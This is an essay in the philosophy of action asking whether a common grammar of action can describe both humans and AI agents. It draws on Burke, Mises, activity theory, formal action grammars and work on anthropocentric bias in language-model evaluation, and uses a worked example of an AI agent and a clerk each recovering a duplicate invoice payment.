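# Can One Grammar of Action Describe Both Humans and AI Systems?

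## What do action, agency and praxis mean, and what would a common grammar be?

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something. Its basic contrast is between what an agent does (an action) and what merely happens to the agent or inside it (a happening). Since Aristotle, philosophers have mostly drawn that contrast from human examples. Engineers now use much of the same vocabulary for software, building "agents" that pursue goals, plan, act on their surroundings and observe the results. One general account of action may cover both cases on equal terms, or the two fields may share only the words.

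### Actions and happenings

A sleeper's arm jerks up because someone has tickled her, while a student's arm goes up because she has a question. A camera might record the same movement both times, but only the student has done anything. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that an arm went up from the fact that someone raised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats this as the classic form of the question. *Action and Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (Onyeukaziri, 2023) quotes Harry Frankfurt, who wanted an account of "the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him".

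On the standard view, an action is behaviour that the agent's own mental states cause, typically a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. The student's movement is an action because her wish to speak and her belief about how classrooms work caused it, whereas the sleeper's movement had no such cause. Donald Davidson gave the view its modern form in the 1960s, and Michael Bratman and others later added intentions to the causes.

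Actions need not be intended in every respect. Someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar she knows nothing about. On the standard view, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because she intended the same event under another description, "turning on the light". This view has rivals. Some philosophers hold that the agent herself, rather than any state or event within her, causes the action. Others explain an action by its goal, without appealing to causes. Elizabeth Anscombe's followers start from what she called practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves.

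Agency is the capacity to act, and theories differ on what that capacity requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a very broad use of the word, in which anything that changes something else is an agent, from the usual narrow use, which covers only beings that act intentionally. Many cases fall between the two. Most people would grant that ants building a nest act in some sense that a fire burning a log does not, and that a person knitting a sweater does something more than the ants do.

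On the standard theory, a being can act intentionally if its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. This definition doesn't refer to a human body, so it seems to apply to machines too, but it is hard to decide what would count as a desire or a belief in a machine.

### Praxis and making

*Praxis* is the Greek word for action, and philosophers have used it in at least three senses. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasted it with *poiesis*, or making. A builder works for the sake of the house, which is separate from the activity of building. Praxis has no such separate product, since "good action itself is its end". Aristotle also held that the lower animals have sensation but are not capable of action, because action begins in choice, and choice joins desire to reasoning.

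In *The Human Condition*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt divided the active life into labour, which keeps the body alive; work, which produces a durable world of things; and action, which goes on directly between people. Action depends on plurality, the fact that many different people share the earth, and on what she called natality, the capacity to begin something new that each person has by being born. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt (1906—1975)*, her "work" corresponds to poiesis, and she contrasted true action with behaviour, which follows habit and rules.

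In a much looser sense, praxis is whatever people do on purpose. Aristotle often used the word this way, as F. H. Peters remarked in a note to his translation, to include everything that a person consciously directs to an end, even theorizing. The economist Ludwig von Mises based praxeology, his general theory of human action, on this sense. In *Human Action*, he studies purposeful behaviour and leaves the inner events that result in it to psychology.

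An AI system could therefore have praxis in the loose sense but not in Aristotle's or Arendt's, and two people who disagree about whether software has praxis may only be using the word in different senses. Because the loose sense can be called "purposeful action" in plain English, the Greek word is more useful if it keeps its demanding senses.

### How an AI agent works

Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a software system that pursues a task over several steps. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* defines it similarly, as a system that takes in information about its environment and acts on that environment with some autonomy, adapts as conditions change, and uses tools when a goal calls for them. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates a continuation of it.

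By itself, such a program cannot open a file or send a letter. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, turns text into actions. Software called the harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the contents of a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model outputs a message to the user. Often the user cares less about that message than about the code, which the agent has by then already changed on the user's machine.

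The model retains nothing between calls, so any continuity comes from the harness, which puts earlier material back into the prompt each time. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window, so once the history passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. Longer-lasting memory is stored in files. According to *Memorix* (2026), the harness loads rule files in full before the loop starts, lists stored procedures ("skills") only by name and description until the model calls for one, and adds ordinary files to the prompt only when the model calls for them.

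According to *Phronix* (2026), the model supplies capability, tools supply action, skills supply procedure, and memory supplies continuity, while the harness determines what input the model receives at each step. On that account, the loop is what makes something an agent. Bolin, however, sometimes uses "agent" for the harness alone. Engineers have evidently not settled which part of the system the word refers to.

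### Two meanings of "agent"

Philosophers and AI researchers compared their uses of the word "agent" at a symposium that the AI research consortium IVADO organized in Montreal on 22 May 2026. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre contrasted the two uses in the first panel. He suggested that in philosophy an agent interacts with its surroundings, adapts to them and directs itself, meaning that it pursues its own ends. In computer science, an agent is a system that performs goal-directed tasks using external tools, reasoning processes and real-time information. He argued that present systems interact and adapt, but that their goals come from outside. A goal is derived if a system has it only because someone else assigned it.

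The disagreements in Montreal cut across disciplines. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, treated agency as a matter of degree and proposed indicators that an engineer could check, such as long-term planning and direct impact on the world. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher, also wanted to stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. He distinguished minimal agency, which involves goal-directed behaviour and some adaptive autonomy, from intentional agency, which requires beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which requires reflection on them. Anandi Hattiangadi, another philosopher, denied that current language models are agents in any meaningful sense.

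Two people can both have their facts about Codex right and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they mean different things by the word. Someone who means a tool-using program will say yes, while someone who means a being with ends of its own may well say no.

### One errand, two workers

Suppose a company has paid a supplier's 4,800-euro invoice twice. The finance manager asks a clerk to recover the second payment. The clerk finds both transfers in the ledger and writes to the supplier, who refuses because the quarter's books have closed and it does not send cash back after that. The clerk rereads the supply contract and notices that it allows credit notes at any time. She asks for one, gets it, and sets the 4,800 euros against the next invoice.

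Now suppose the manager types the same request to an AI agent with access to the ledger, the contracts folder and the company's mail. The harness places the request in a prompt. The model outputs a call to search the ledger, and then a call to send a letter to the supplier. The refusal comes back as text, and the harness appends it to the prompt. The model then outputs a call to open the contract, and after that a letter requesting a credit note. The supplier agrees, and the run ends with a two-line message to the manager.

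Nobody had mentioned credit notes to the clerk or to the AI agent. An auditor who saw only the correspondence might not be able to tell which of them had handled the matter.

### What a grammar of action would be

English grammar does not require the subject of a sentence to be alive. "The cook boiled the water" and "The kettle boiled the water" have the same grammar. Both have a subject, a verb and an object, and either can become a clause in a longer sentence by the same rules.

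A grammar of action would describe the roles that any action contains and how actions combine, much as ordinary grammar describes the parts of a sentence and how they fit together. It would not specify what kind of being fills the roles. In the refund case, the roles are an agent, means (the letters and the contract), an object (the 4,800 euros), a setting (the firm's dealings with its supplier) and a purpose (getting the money back).

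Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, called for a common "grammar" for describing interactions between people and AI systems, which would describe both coherently and systematically record where they differ. He offered only preliminaries to this grammar. He proposed replacing "actor" with "actant" to loosen the tie to human beings, and defined agency as an actant's ability to influence its environment and bring about effects. He argued that agency is more than causality because it implies authorship, but he allowed authorship to be impersonal, which makes the condition easy to meet. Suppose the company's bank had a software rule that reverses any transfer with a repeated reference number. The rule would have returned the 4,800 euros too, and it is hard to see what in Schreiber's definition would stop it from counting as an agent.

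To describe both the clerk and the AI agent, a common grammar would need the same roles for each. If the clerk's case needs a role for purpose and the software's case doesn't, the two don't share a grammar. The rules for combining steps would also have to be the same. The clerk opened the contract in order to find another route, and looked for another route because the direct one had failed. A common grammar would have to let "in order to" and "because that failed" join steps in the same way in both cases.

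The third requirement, that humans and AI systems pass the same tests to fill a role, will probably cause the most trouble. Suppose the clerk has a purpose only if she wants the money back or at least sees a reason to get it, while the AI agent has one as soon as an instruction appears in its prompt. "Purpose" then covers two different conditions, and we have two grammars that share a vocabulary rather than one. The tests must also exclude some things. If the bank's reversal rule passes them all, the grammar fits the clerk and the AI agent only because it fits nearly everything.

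Two opposite errors are possible here. Anthropocentrism means treating the human form of a capacity as the standard for every other case, as when a test for memory requires the experience of recollection simply because human memory often involves it. Anthropomorphism means ascribing human traits to something because of a surface resemblance. Schreiber warned against comparing artificial neural networks to neural tissue, and equally against describing the human brain as a computer. In Montreal, Sebo cautioned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, whose own aims depend heavily on biology and upbringing. His caution applies to the refund case, where the clerk did not choose her goal either; her manager gave it to her. Anyone who disqualifies the software because its goal is derived has to explain why the clerk's case is different.

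### Whether the description fits, and whether the same thing is going on

The kettle sentence is good English, but no one concludes from it that kettles cook. Arguments about AI often confuse whether the same description fits two cases with whether the same thing is happening in both.

If a description of human action also fits an AI system, that alone is weak evidence that the two function alike. People readily explain even the movements of animated objects by desires and beliefs, as the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. "It met a refusal and looked for another way" is true of the clerk and, on an ordinary reading, of the AI agent in the refund case. It could be true of the agent even if nothing in the software corresponded to the clerk's understanding of the refusal. At the Montreal symposium, the computer scientist Audrey Durand worried about inferring from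 similar behaviour that people and AI systems have a deeper similarity in how they function, and Hattiangadi made the same point about language models.

Conversely, a difference in mechanism does not by itself make the shared description false. People can correctly say that a board of directors refused an offer and then looked for a better one, without supposing that the board has a brain. Similarly, the fact that the model samples its output afresh on every call does not by itself rule out a correct description in terms of goals and means.

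Schreiber answered the two questions differently. He held that people and AI systems can be equal in functional and practical terms, although they are unequal in what they are. Not everyone accepts that there are two questions. For an instrumentalist such as Daniel Dennett, it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour, and no further fact about its inner states is required. For a realist, the ascription is justified only if the system has the right internal states with the right contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an instrumentalist therefore finds no obvious obstacle to ascribing intentional agency to machines, while for a realist it is far from obvious that doing so is justified.

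The tests in a common grammar will eventually commit it to one side of that dispute. If the test for having a purpose is based only on how a system changes course after a refusal, the clerk and the AI agent may both pass, and what goes on inside them remains a separate question. If the test requires that a desire cause the change, nobody can apply it to the AI agent without first deciding what a desire in such a system would be.

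## Can the parts of an action be listed without mentioning human beings?

The roles in the refund case (agent, means, object, setting and purpose) resemble a list that the American literary critic Kenneth Burke published in 1945. Economists, psychologists and students of folk tales have drawn up similar lists, and a few researchers have added rules for combining the parts. In most of these schemes, anything can fill most of the roles. They usually require a human being at one or two points, which differ from scheme to scheme.

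### Burke's five terms

In *A Grammar of Motives*, Burke (1945) held that a complete account of what someone did and why must name five things: the act (what happened), the scene (where and when), the agent (who), the agency (how, or with what) and the purpose (why). Burke used "agency" for an instrument, not the capacity to act, so "means" is the safer word. In one of his examples, a prisoner (agent) cuts his bonds (act) with a file (means) to escape (purpose) from a locked room (scene).

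The same thing can fill different roles. War can be a means to an end, a collective act or, for a cult of war, a purpose. For a conscript it is a scene, and in mythology it is an agent, the war god. Burke classed machines as instruments, but added that in large enough numbers they become the scene of industrial life. So far, nothing prevents a program from filling any of the five roles.

Burke also paired the terms into ten "ratios", each of which explains one term by another. A speaker who said President Roosevelt should have unusual powers because the country was in an unusual situation was deriving the act from the scene. A newspaper that explained Russian resistance to Hitler by the Russians' love of their soil was deriving the act from the agents. People explain software both ways too. If the AI agent in the refund case had sent the supplier a rude letter, one engineer might have blamed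 the prompt and another the model.

The word "act" brings in the requirement of a human being. For Burke, a verb names an act only if it implies consciousness or purpose. A man who trips over an obstruction merely moves, but he acts if he decides during the fall to go through with it as a rebuke to whoever left the obstruction there. Burke defined the basic unit of action as "the human body in conscious or purposive motion", which excludes software. But he also thought many modern jobs, including filing, bookkeeping and accounting, contained very little action. By that standard, a clerk searching a ledger for a double payment is barely acting.

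Burke later put more weight on language. *Kenneth Burke on Motion and Action* (2008) traces his slogan "things move, people act" to a 1972 essay. In a 1978 essay in *On Human Nature*, Burke defined action as behaviour made possible by a learned, conventional symbol system, such as speech, mathematics or traffic signals. This excludes bees, because their signals are inborn. Animals also can't use their signals to discuss signalling: "A dog can bark but he can't bark a tract on barking." Burke added three axioms. Motion can exist without action, since the sea would go on thrashing about with nobody there to name it. Action can't exist without motion, since speech needs nerves and vibrating air. And action cannot be reduced to motion.

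A language model fits this definition much better than the earlier one. It has no inborn language, it learns the languages in its training text, and it can write an essay about essays. But Burke also grounded the self in a body, with a nervous system whose sensations no other organism feels. He doesn't make clear whether an artificial symbol user without such a body could act, since he had no need to address that question in 1978.

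Burke's readers haven't settled the matter either. *Kenneth Burke on Motion and Action* describes several commentators who inserted a middle term between motion and action, and notes that Burke had already supplied one, "attitude". The Kenneth Burke Society (2025) asked contributors to its conference on AI how AI complicates each of the five terms. Its call for papers cites Daniel Plate and James Hutson, who regard AI as an extension of human symbolic action. On their view, a person is still the agent and AI is a means.

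### Ends, means and needs

Ludwig von Mises founded praxeology and Tadeusz Kotarbiński founded praxiology, both general theories of action. Mises was born in Lviv in 1881, and Kotarbiński took his doctorate there in 1912. Bukała and Gasparski describe the two schools as independent.

Mises began from the claim that human beings act, that is, they use means to reach ends. His followers call this the action axiom and add that anyone who argues against it is already acting. Neither means nor ends are limited to particular kinds of things. An end is whatever the actor aims at, and a thing becomes a means when someone plans to use it for an end and does so. The supply contract, for example, was only a document in a folder until the clerk saw how to use it to get around the refusal.

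The restriction lies in what starts an action. According to Mises, the actor must feel some uneasiness, imagine a better state of affairs and expect that behaviour can bring it about. Few people would say that the AI agent is uneasy about the 4,800 euros, but the clerk may not be either, since the money belongs to the company. A follower of Mises could reply that she shows a preference by doing the job rather than refusing it. But this reduces uneasiness to a preference that shows in choice, and the AI agent also "chose" one tool call over others. Uneasiness no longer separates the clerk from the software if it is only a label for whatever lies behind purposeful behaviour, but if it is a feeling, every bored employee must have it for the theory to hold.

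Kotarbiński was more interested in how well people act. *The Virtues and Vices of Kotarbiński's Praxiology* presents his theory as analytic philosophy of action organised around effectiveness, and warns against assuming from the shared name that it resembles Mises's project. His standards for good work, such as effectiveness and economy, apply to software unchanged. One can count the letters each worker sent and calculate what each recovery cost. His definition of an agent is harder to apply to software, because it requires someone whose free impulse causes an event, as when a person presses on a tool. In the software's case, the obvious free impulse is the manager's when she sends the request, which would make her the agent and everything after her keystroke a long and complicated tool. The clerk's case differs because her own free impulses come between the manager's request and the letters.

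Activity theory, which grew out of Soviet psychology, describes a subject who uses tools to work on an object. Lev Vygotsky contributed the idea that people act on things through tools and signs. Aleksei Leontiev then distinguished three levels. An activity as a whole has a motive, the actions within it have goals, and the routine operations that make up an action depend on conditions. Leontiev's best-known example is a beater on a hunt, who frightens the game away from himself. This would be an absurd way to get food on its own, but it makes sense because other hunters are waiting where the animals will run, and he will get a share. Scaring the animals is the goal of the beater's action, and food is his motive for the whole activity.

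Like the beater, the clerk has a goal that meets no need of hers, which is to recover the money. Her motive is presumably her wages. Activity theory distinguishes her from the AI agent by motive. It defines a motive as an object that meets a need, so only a being with needs can have one. Animals also have needs, so this condition isn't limited to humans. In 2006, Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who applied activity theory to the design of computer systems, therefore distinguished agency based on needs from agency that people delegate to things.

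### Roles that anything can fill

The semiotician A. J. Greimas did not require any part of an action to be human. In the 1960s he reduced the stock characters in Vladimir Propp's study of Russian folk tales to six roles, which he called actants: subject and object, sender and receiver, helper and opponent. A person, a sword or an abstraction such as ambition can fill any of them. In the refund case, the supplier is the opponent, the contract is a helper, and the manager is the sender, who sets the subject's task. Burke's five terms include no separate term for the sender. In Greimas's scheme, this role shows that the goal came from someone else, in the same way for the clerk and the AI agent.

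Greimas used the term "actant" to describe stories. The French sociologist Bruno Latour applied it to the real world, where an actant is anything that makes a difference to what happens. A speed bump is an actant because it slows drivers down, as a police officer might, though they slow to protect their suspension rather than to obey the law. Latour wanted sociologists to stop deciding in advance that only people count, but he didn't suppose that the bump intends anything. *Large Language Models as Revolutionary Media Objects* (Lungu, 2025) draws on the same tradition to describe language models as part of the infrastructure of digital capitalism.

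Latour's "actant" is as neutral as a role can be, but it drops the distinction with which the philosophy of action began, between what someone does and what merely happens to them. When the sleeper is tickled and their arm jerks, the tickler and the arm are both actants, and Latour's vocabulary gives no way to say that the sleeper did nothing.

### Grammars with rules

A grammar also needs rules for combining the roles. Pastra and Aloimonos (2012), in *The minimalist grammar of action*, borrowed their rules from Noam Chomsky's theory of syntax. They wanted a generative grammar, meaning a finite set of elements and rules that produces every well-formed action and nothing else.

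Their basic elements, or terminals, are simple bodily movements such as extending an arm. Each action has a tool, which may be a body part or something the body part holds. It may have an affected object and a place, and it must have a goal. Four rules build the structure. In them A is a bare movement, A′ an action under construction and A″ a complete one, and brackets mark what is optional:

1. A′ → A, tool
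2. A′ → A′, (affected object)
3. A′ → (place), A′
4. A″ → goal, A′

Suppose someone reaches for a knife, takes hold of it and cuts some bread. The derivation runs from the bottom up:

1. "Extend" merges with "hand" by rule 1. The hand isn't touching anything yet, so the place for an object stays empty.
2. "Enclose" merges with "hand" by rule 1, and the result merges with "knife" by rule 2.
3. The two movements share a tool, the hand, so they join to form a larger action, grasping the knife. The empty place in the first step now refers to the knife, since that is what the hand was reaching for.
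4. "Cut" merges with "knife" by rule 1 and with "bread" by rule 2. The knife was the object of the grasping and is the tool of the cutting, which joins the two actions.
5. Nothing is left to merge, so rule 4 adds the goal at the top.

Merge joins two elements into one. Recursion allows the result of one merge to enter another, so the sequence could continue without limit. The third operation, move, deals with interruptions. Someone may reach for a glass with one hand, pick up a ball with the other and only then grasp the glass. The grammar links the reach to the later grasp, much as English speakers link "which contract" to the end of "Which contract did she read?"

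The goal governs every movement beneath it. Pastra and Aloimonos cite an experiment in which typically developing children picked up food. If they were going to eat it, the muscles that open the mouth became active before the hand had closed. The AI agent is loosely similar, because the manager's request is in the prompt at every call and can influence the first step as well as the last.

The grammar has no separate role for an agent because every terminal already includes a human or animal body part. To apply it to the AI agent, we would have to let a tool call take the place of the moving hand. The grammar could then describe part of the refund case. For both the AI agent and the clerk, the contract is first the object of the reading and then the tool of the second letter, just as the knife is first the object and then the tool. But the rules join steps only through timing and shared tools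 or objects, so they can't record that the second letter followed because the first had failed. A common grammar needs to include that kind of link.

Pastra and Aloimonos proposed using the grammar as a planner for robots. A robot could try out the objects in front of it as tools or as things to act on, without first identifying them. Later, in 2015, Aloimonos and other colleagues published a system that used a related grammar to turn cooking videos from the web into commands for a robot. The system used the grammar to transfer the structure of a human action to a machine with a different body.

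Whether action shares the structure of language is a separate question. *Hierarchical Structure in Language and Action* (Coopmans, Kaushik and Martin, 2023) compares the two using set theory. In language, grouping changes meaning. "The woman saw the man with binoculars" means that the man had the binoculars if "with binoculars" is grouped with "the man", and that the woman used them if it is grouped with "saw". The paper therefore describes syntax as a magma, which is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set. Different groupings in a magma can give different results, and in this one (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z differs from x ⊕ (y ⊕ z).

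This formalism is both too strong and too weak to describe action. Take four steps in making tea, which are filling the kettle, switching it on, putting a teabag in the cup and pouring in the hot water. The magma is too strong because it treats different groupings of these steps as different actions, although anyone watching would see the same tea made in the same way. It is too weak because it works with unordered sets, so it can't require that the kettle be filled before it is switched on.

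Coopmans and colleagues replaced it with a trace monoid, which has two operations. The first, ∗, puts steps in a fixed order. The second, ⊗, allows two sequences to interleave freely as long as each keeps its own internal order. The teabag can go in at any time before the water does, so the plan for black tea is

((a ∗ b) ⊗ c) ∗ d,

which permits exactly three sequences: abcd, acbd and cabd. (Coopmans and colleagues give the derivation as (a ∗ b) ⊗ (c ∗ d), but by their own definition that would also allow someone to pour the water before filling the kettle.) All the sequences that bring about the same change in the world form one class, and the goal is the label on that class.

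Coopmans and colleagues concluded that action doesn't need the formalism of language. Action sequences have a history of how their parts were put together, but they lack the freestanding hierarchy of syntax. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical even though it makes no sense, whereas the only thing wrong with running a coffee grinder before adding the beans is that it doesn't produce ground coffee. On this view, the interrupted actions that Pastra and Aloimonos explain by the syntactic operation "move" are cases where one step has to come before another. The argument against recursion is weaker. Coopmans and colleagues say only that nobody has shown that actions contain actions of the same type, and that nobody can show it without a theory of action types.

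This mostly supports a common grammar, because the definition of a trace monoid doesn't mention the human body, and a program can satisfy it as easily as a person can. The problem is the definition of a goal. If a goal is the change that a sequence brings about, an attempt that fails has no goal, or has the wrong one. If the supplier had refused everything and the clerk's letters had only annoyed it, they would belong to the class of sequences that annoy suppliers, although she was never trying to do that.

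### The refund, role by role

The table combines roles from these schemes and applies them to the refund case. "Disputed" marks the cells on which people disagree.

| Role | The clerk | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The clerk | Disputed: the model, the harness, both together, or the manager |
| Sender | The finance manager | The finance manager |
| Act | Recovering the payment (disputed for the routine parts, if Burke is right about bookkeeping) | Disputed: recovering the payment, or producing text that causes its recovery |
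| Means | Ledger, letters, contract | Ledger, letters, contract |
| Moving part | Her hands | Disputed: none, or the tool call |
| Object | The 4,800 euros | The 4,800 euros |
| Setting | The firm's dealings with its supplier | The same dealings, as far as they reach the prompt |
| Purpose | Getting the money back | Disputed: getting the money back, or none beyond the manager's |
| Motive | Probably her wages | Disputed: none, or the firm's need for its money |
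| Link after the refusal | It sent her to the contract | Disputed: it sent the system to the contract, or a call to open the contract merely followed |

The cells for sender, means, object and setting cause little trouble. They describe what surrounds the worker, and an auditor could fill them in from the correspondence and the system's logs. The disputes are about what the worker is, whether it acted, and what it was trying to achieve.

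The disputes have several sources. The one over the agent is partly about where to draw its boundary, and some theorists would draw it round a larger system of people and machines. The one over the moving part comes from using a grammar designed for bodies, and stipulating what counts as a moving part could end it. Purpose and motive are harder to settle, because some people require only that the system's behaviour be directed at a result, while others require that the result matter to the system. The last row also depends on purpose, since "because that failed" implies that something was trying to succeed.

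### A grammar that fits thermostats

All five of Burke's roles apply to a thermostat heating a room. The thermostat is the agent, the boiler is its means, the living room is the scene, heating the air is the act, and a temperature of 20 degrees is the purpose. So we learn nothing about the AI agent from the fact that the scheme fits it too.

The same complaint applies to the grammars with rules. Coopmans and colleagues point out that anyone can draw a tree over any sequence, and that only independent evidence can show that the tree explains something. Pastra and Aloimonos suggest that their procedure could also analyse a door that the wind blows shut, with the force of the wind as the tool. Their fourth rule would still require a goal, and because they identify the goal with the final action in the sequence, the wind would have the goal of closing the door.

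Burke could accept much of this. He offered his terms as questions that any full account of a deed has to answer, and left the answers to particular philosophies. Terms that apply to everything can still distinguish one thing from another, as latitude and longitude do for places on Earth. Similarly, the table of roles shows that people who disagree about the AI agent agree about the contract and the money. But a list of questions explains nothing until someone answers them, so being able to put a system in the "agent" column is no evidence that it acts.

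Rules for combining steps can do better, because they can be false of a system. If someone cuts the wire to the boiler, an ordinary thermostat keeps closing the same switch. In trace monoid terms, it has one sequence for reaching its goal, whereas the clerk and the AI agent each had at least two and changed from one to the other after a refusal. When we describe them this way, we are predicting what they will do when something blocks them. We could test the prediction by removing the credit-note clause from the contract and running the errand again, to see whether each worker finds a third route, reports back to the manager or sends the same letter until someone stops it. The bank's rule for reversing duplicate transfers would fail such a test.

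But a satnav would pass a test of flexibility, since it works out a new route when the driver misses a turning, and few people think that a satnav acts. The test also excludes some actions. Someone who presses a broken doorbell three times and walks away has shown no more flexibility than the thermostat, but she was certainly doing something. Flexible pursuit of a result therefore distinguishes the AI agent from the thermostat without distinguishing actions from happenings. To do that, a grammar would have to say what it takes to be an agent or to have a purpose, and the schemes disagree most about those two roles.

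## What makes a comparison between human and machine action fair?

People are the agents we know best, so anyone who writes a test for agency or purpose will probably have people in mind. Such a test can lead to two errors, anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism.

### Seeing too much and seeing too little

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often researchers' wording suggests the first error. They used a small language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of phrases such as "the model" in abstracts of computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. Among papers about large language models, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40% to 48%. Wording is weak evidence of belief, since people also call ships "she". But Ibrahim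 and Cheng saw the same habit in how researchers test models, often with exams written for people. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do much else that lawyers do, but this may not be true of a model.

The primatologist Frans de Waal called the second error "anthropodenial", the refusal to see humanlike traits in other animals when they are there. In one of his examples, gibbons did badly for years at tasks that required pulling in food with a string. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck noticed that a gibbon's long, hooked hand is well suited to swinging from branches but poor at picking up a string from a flat surface. When he raised the strings to shoulder height, the gibbons pulled in the food.

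De Waal argued that when closely related species, such as humans and apes, behave alike, their shared ancestry makes it likely that they do so for similar reasons. The AI agent in the refund case shares no ancestry with the clerk. It learned from text that people like her wrote, which could explain why their letters are similar even if their reasons are not.

### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

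Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, consider it a bias to judge language models by human standards without good reason, and they describe two types of this bias.

The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the capacity the test targets, when something else may have caused the failure. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, for example, we could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or we could check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared the two methods and found that the second often gave better results. Asking the model adds another task, talking about grammar, which has little to do with following it.

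It isn't always clear what counts as an extra task. One research team gave models puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" and found that they did as well as the average person or better. When critics shuffled the alphabet, the models' scores fell, and the critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The first team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool. People have to count too, but they can look back at the shuffled letters. Both sides accepted the scores but disagreed about whether counting was part of the ability.

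A model may also fail because it had too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds of processing it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

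The second type, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's correct answers because it didn't reach them the way a human would. The method should instead be judged by whether it works on new cases. Millière and Rathkopf use the example of addition. A model that has learned a general procedure can add, even if humans have never used that procedure, but a model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums can't, because it fails when a sum is missing from the table.

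Humans are arguably the only clear example of thinking in language, and so the only yardstick. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from the human case, but they treat it as a guide to what to look for rather than a list of requirements. They add that if a capacity is defined partly by what the system is physically made of, software fails by definition, whatever experiments show. They therefore want to compare procedures regardless of the material that carries them out.

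For many capacities, what a system is made of doesn't seem to matter, but that can't be a general rule. It isn't chauvinism to say that a computer model of a stomach digests nothing. If agency is more like digestion than like addition, what the system is made of may matter. Someone who says so needs an argument, but isn't biased merely for holding the view.

### Comparing machines with people at their best

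Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who works on animal and machine minds, coined the word "anthropofabulation" for a related mistake: defining a capacity by its human version and then exaggerating how good that version is. Critics who do this compare the machine with an idealised human rather than with actual people.

According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), models that had seemed poor judges of grammar scored at or near the maximum on most constructions once researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to paired sentences. The exception was centre embedding, as in "The letter the clerk the manager hired wrote arrived". Such sentences are grammatical, but people also do little better than chance at judging them.

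Theories of action are open to the same mistake. The clerk may have weighed her options, seen that the contract might offer another route and opened it for that reason. Or she may have opened it because it was already on her desk, or because she always rereads the contract when a supplier is difficult. People also sincerely give reasons for their behaviour that were not the real ones. If only careful deliberation counts as action, the AI agent fails the test, and so does the clerk most of the time.

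### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish what a system can do under ideal conditions (competence) from what it does on a given occasion (performance). The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky, and in 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Researchers who study people check for both possibilities, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models nearly always check only for good performance without competence.

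Andrew Lampinen showed how much this can matter when he re-examined a study of subject-verb agreement. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes both experiments. In the original, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man holds are for his car", the models almost always gave "holds" the right form. But when the researchers added "near the cabinet" between "man" and "holds", the models fell below chance. People generally did better than the models on the longer sentences, so the models seemed to lack people's grasp of nested structure.

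Lampinen pointed out that the two groups had taken different tests. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no explanation. He therefore gave another model, Chinchilla, a few example sentences before testing it. He used two versions, one with 7 billion parameters (numbers set during training) and one with 70 billion.

| Examples given first | Smaller model (7 billion) | Larger model (70 billion) |
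|---|---|---|
| Two | At least as good as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences | Better than people on almost all the nested structures |
| Eight | Significantly better than with two | Significantly better than with two |

Two examples contained less information than the people had received. Lampinen's experiment therefore shows that the original comparison couldn't support a general conclusion about what language models lack. It doesn't show that GPT-2 would have passed with the same help, because he also used a different and larger model. All these models are old now, but the lesson about method still applies.

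The distinction also carries a risk, because if every failure can be blamed on bad conditions, nobody can ever show that a system lacks a capacity. To prevent this, anyone who blames an auxiliary factor should change it and see whether the performance returns, as Beck did with the strings. Suppose the AI agent in the refund case had never opened the contract. Before concluding that it couldn't look for another route, an engineer should check that the list of tools included the contracts folder and that the prompt included the supplier's refusal. If both were in order and the agent still sent the same letter twenty times, bad conditions would be a less plausible explanation.

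### Which people, and how many attempts?

"Human level" sounds like a fixed height, but it depends on who took the test. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, five people each answered 300 questions, and their combined accuracy of 85.27% is the human baseline. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that such baselines often come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as students or online workers. They propose to measure difficulty against the whole population of the world. If *p* is the share of all people who could answer a question, its level is

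L = −log_B(p).

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2. Romero and colleagues estimated the base separately for each ability and found that going up one level divides the share of people who succeed by about 17 for attention and about 5 for knowledge. "Two levels above the average person" can therefore mean very different things depending on the ability.

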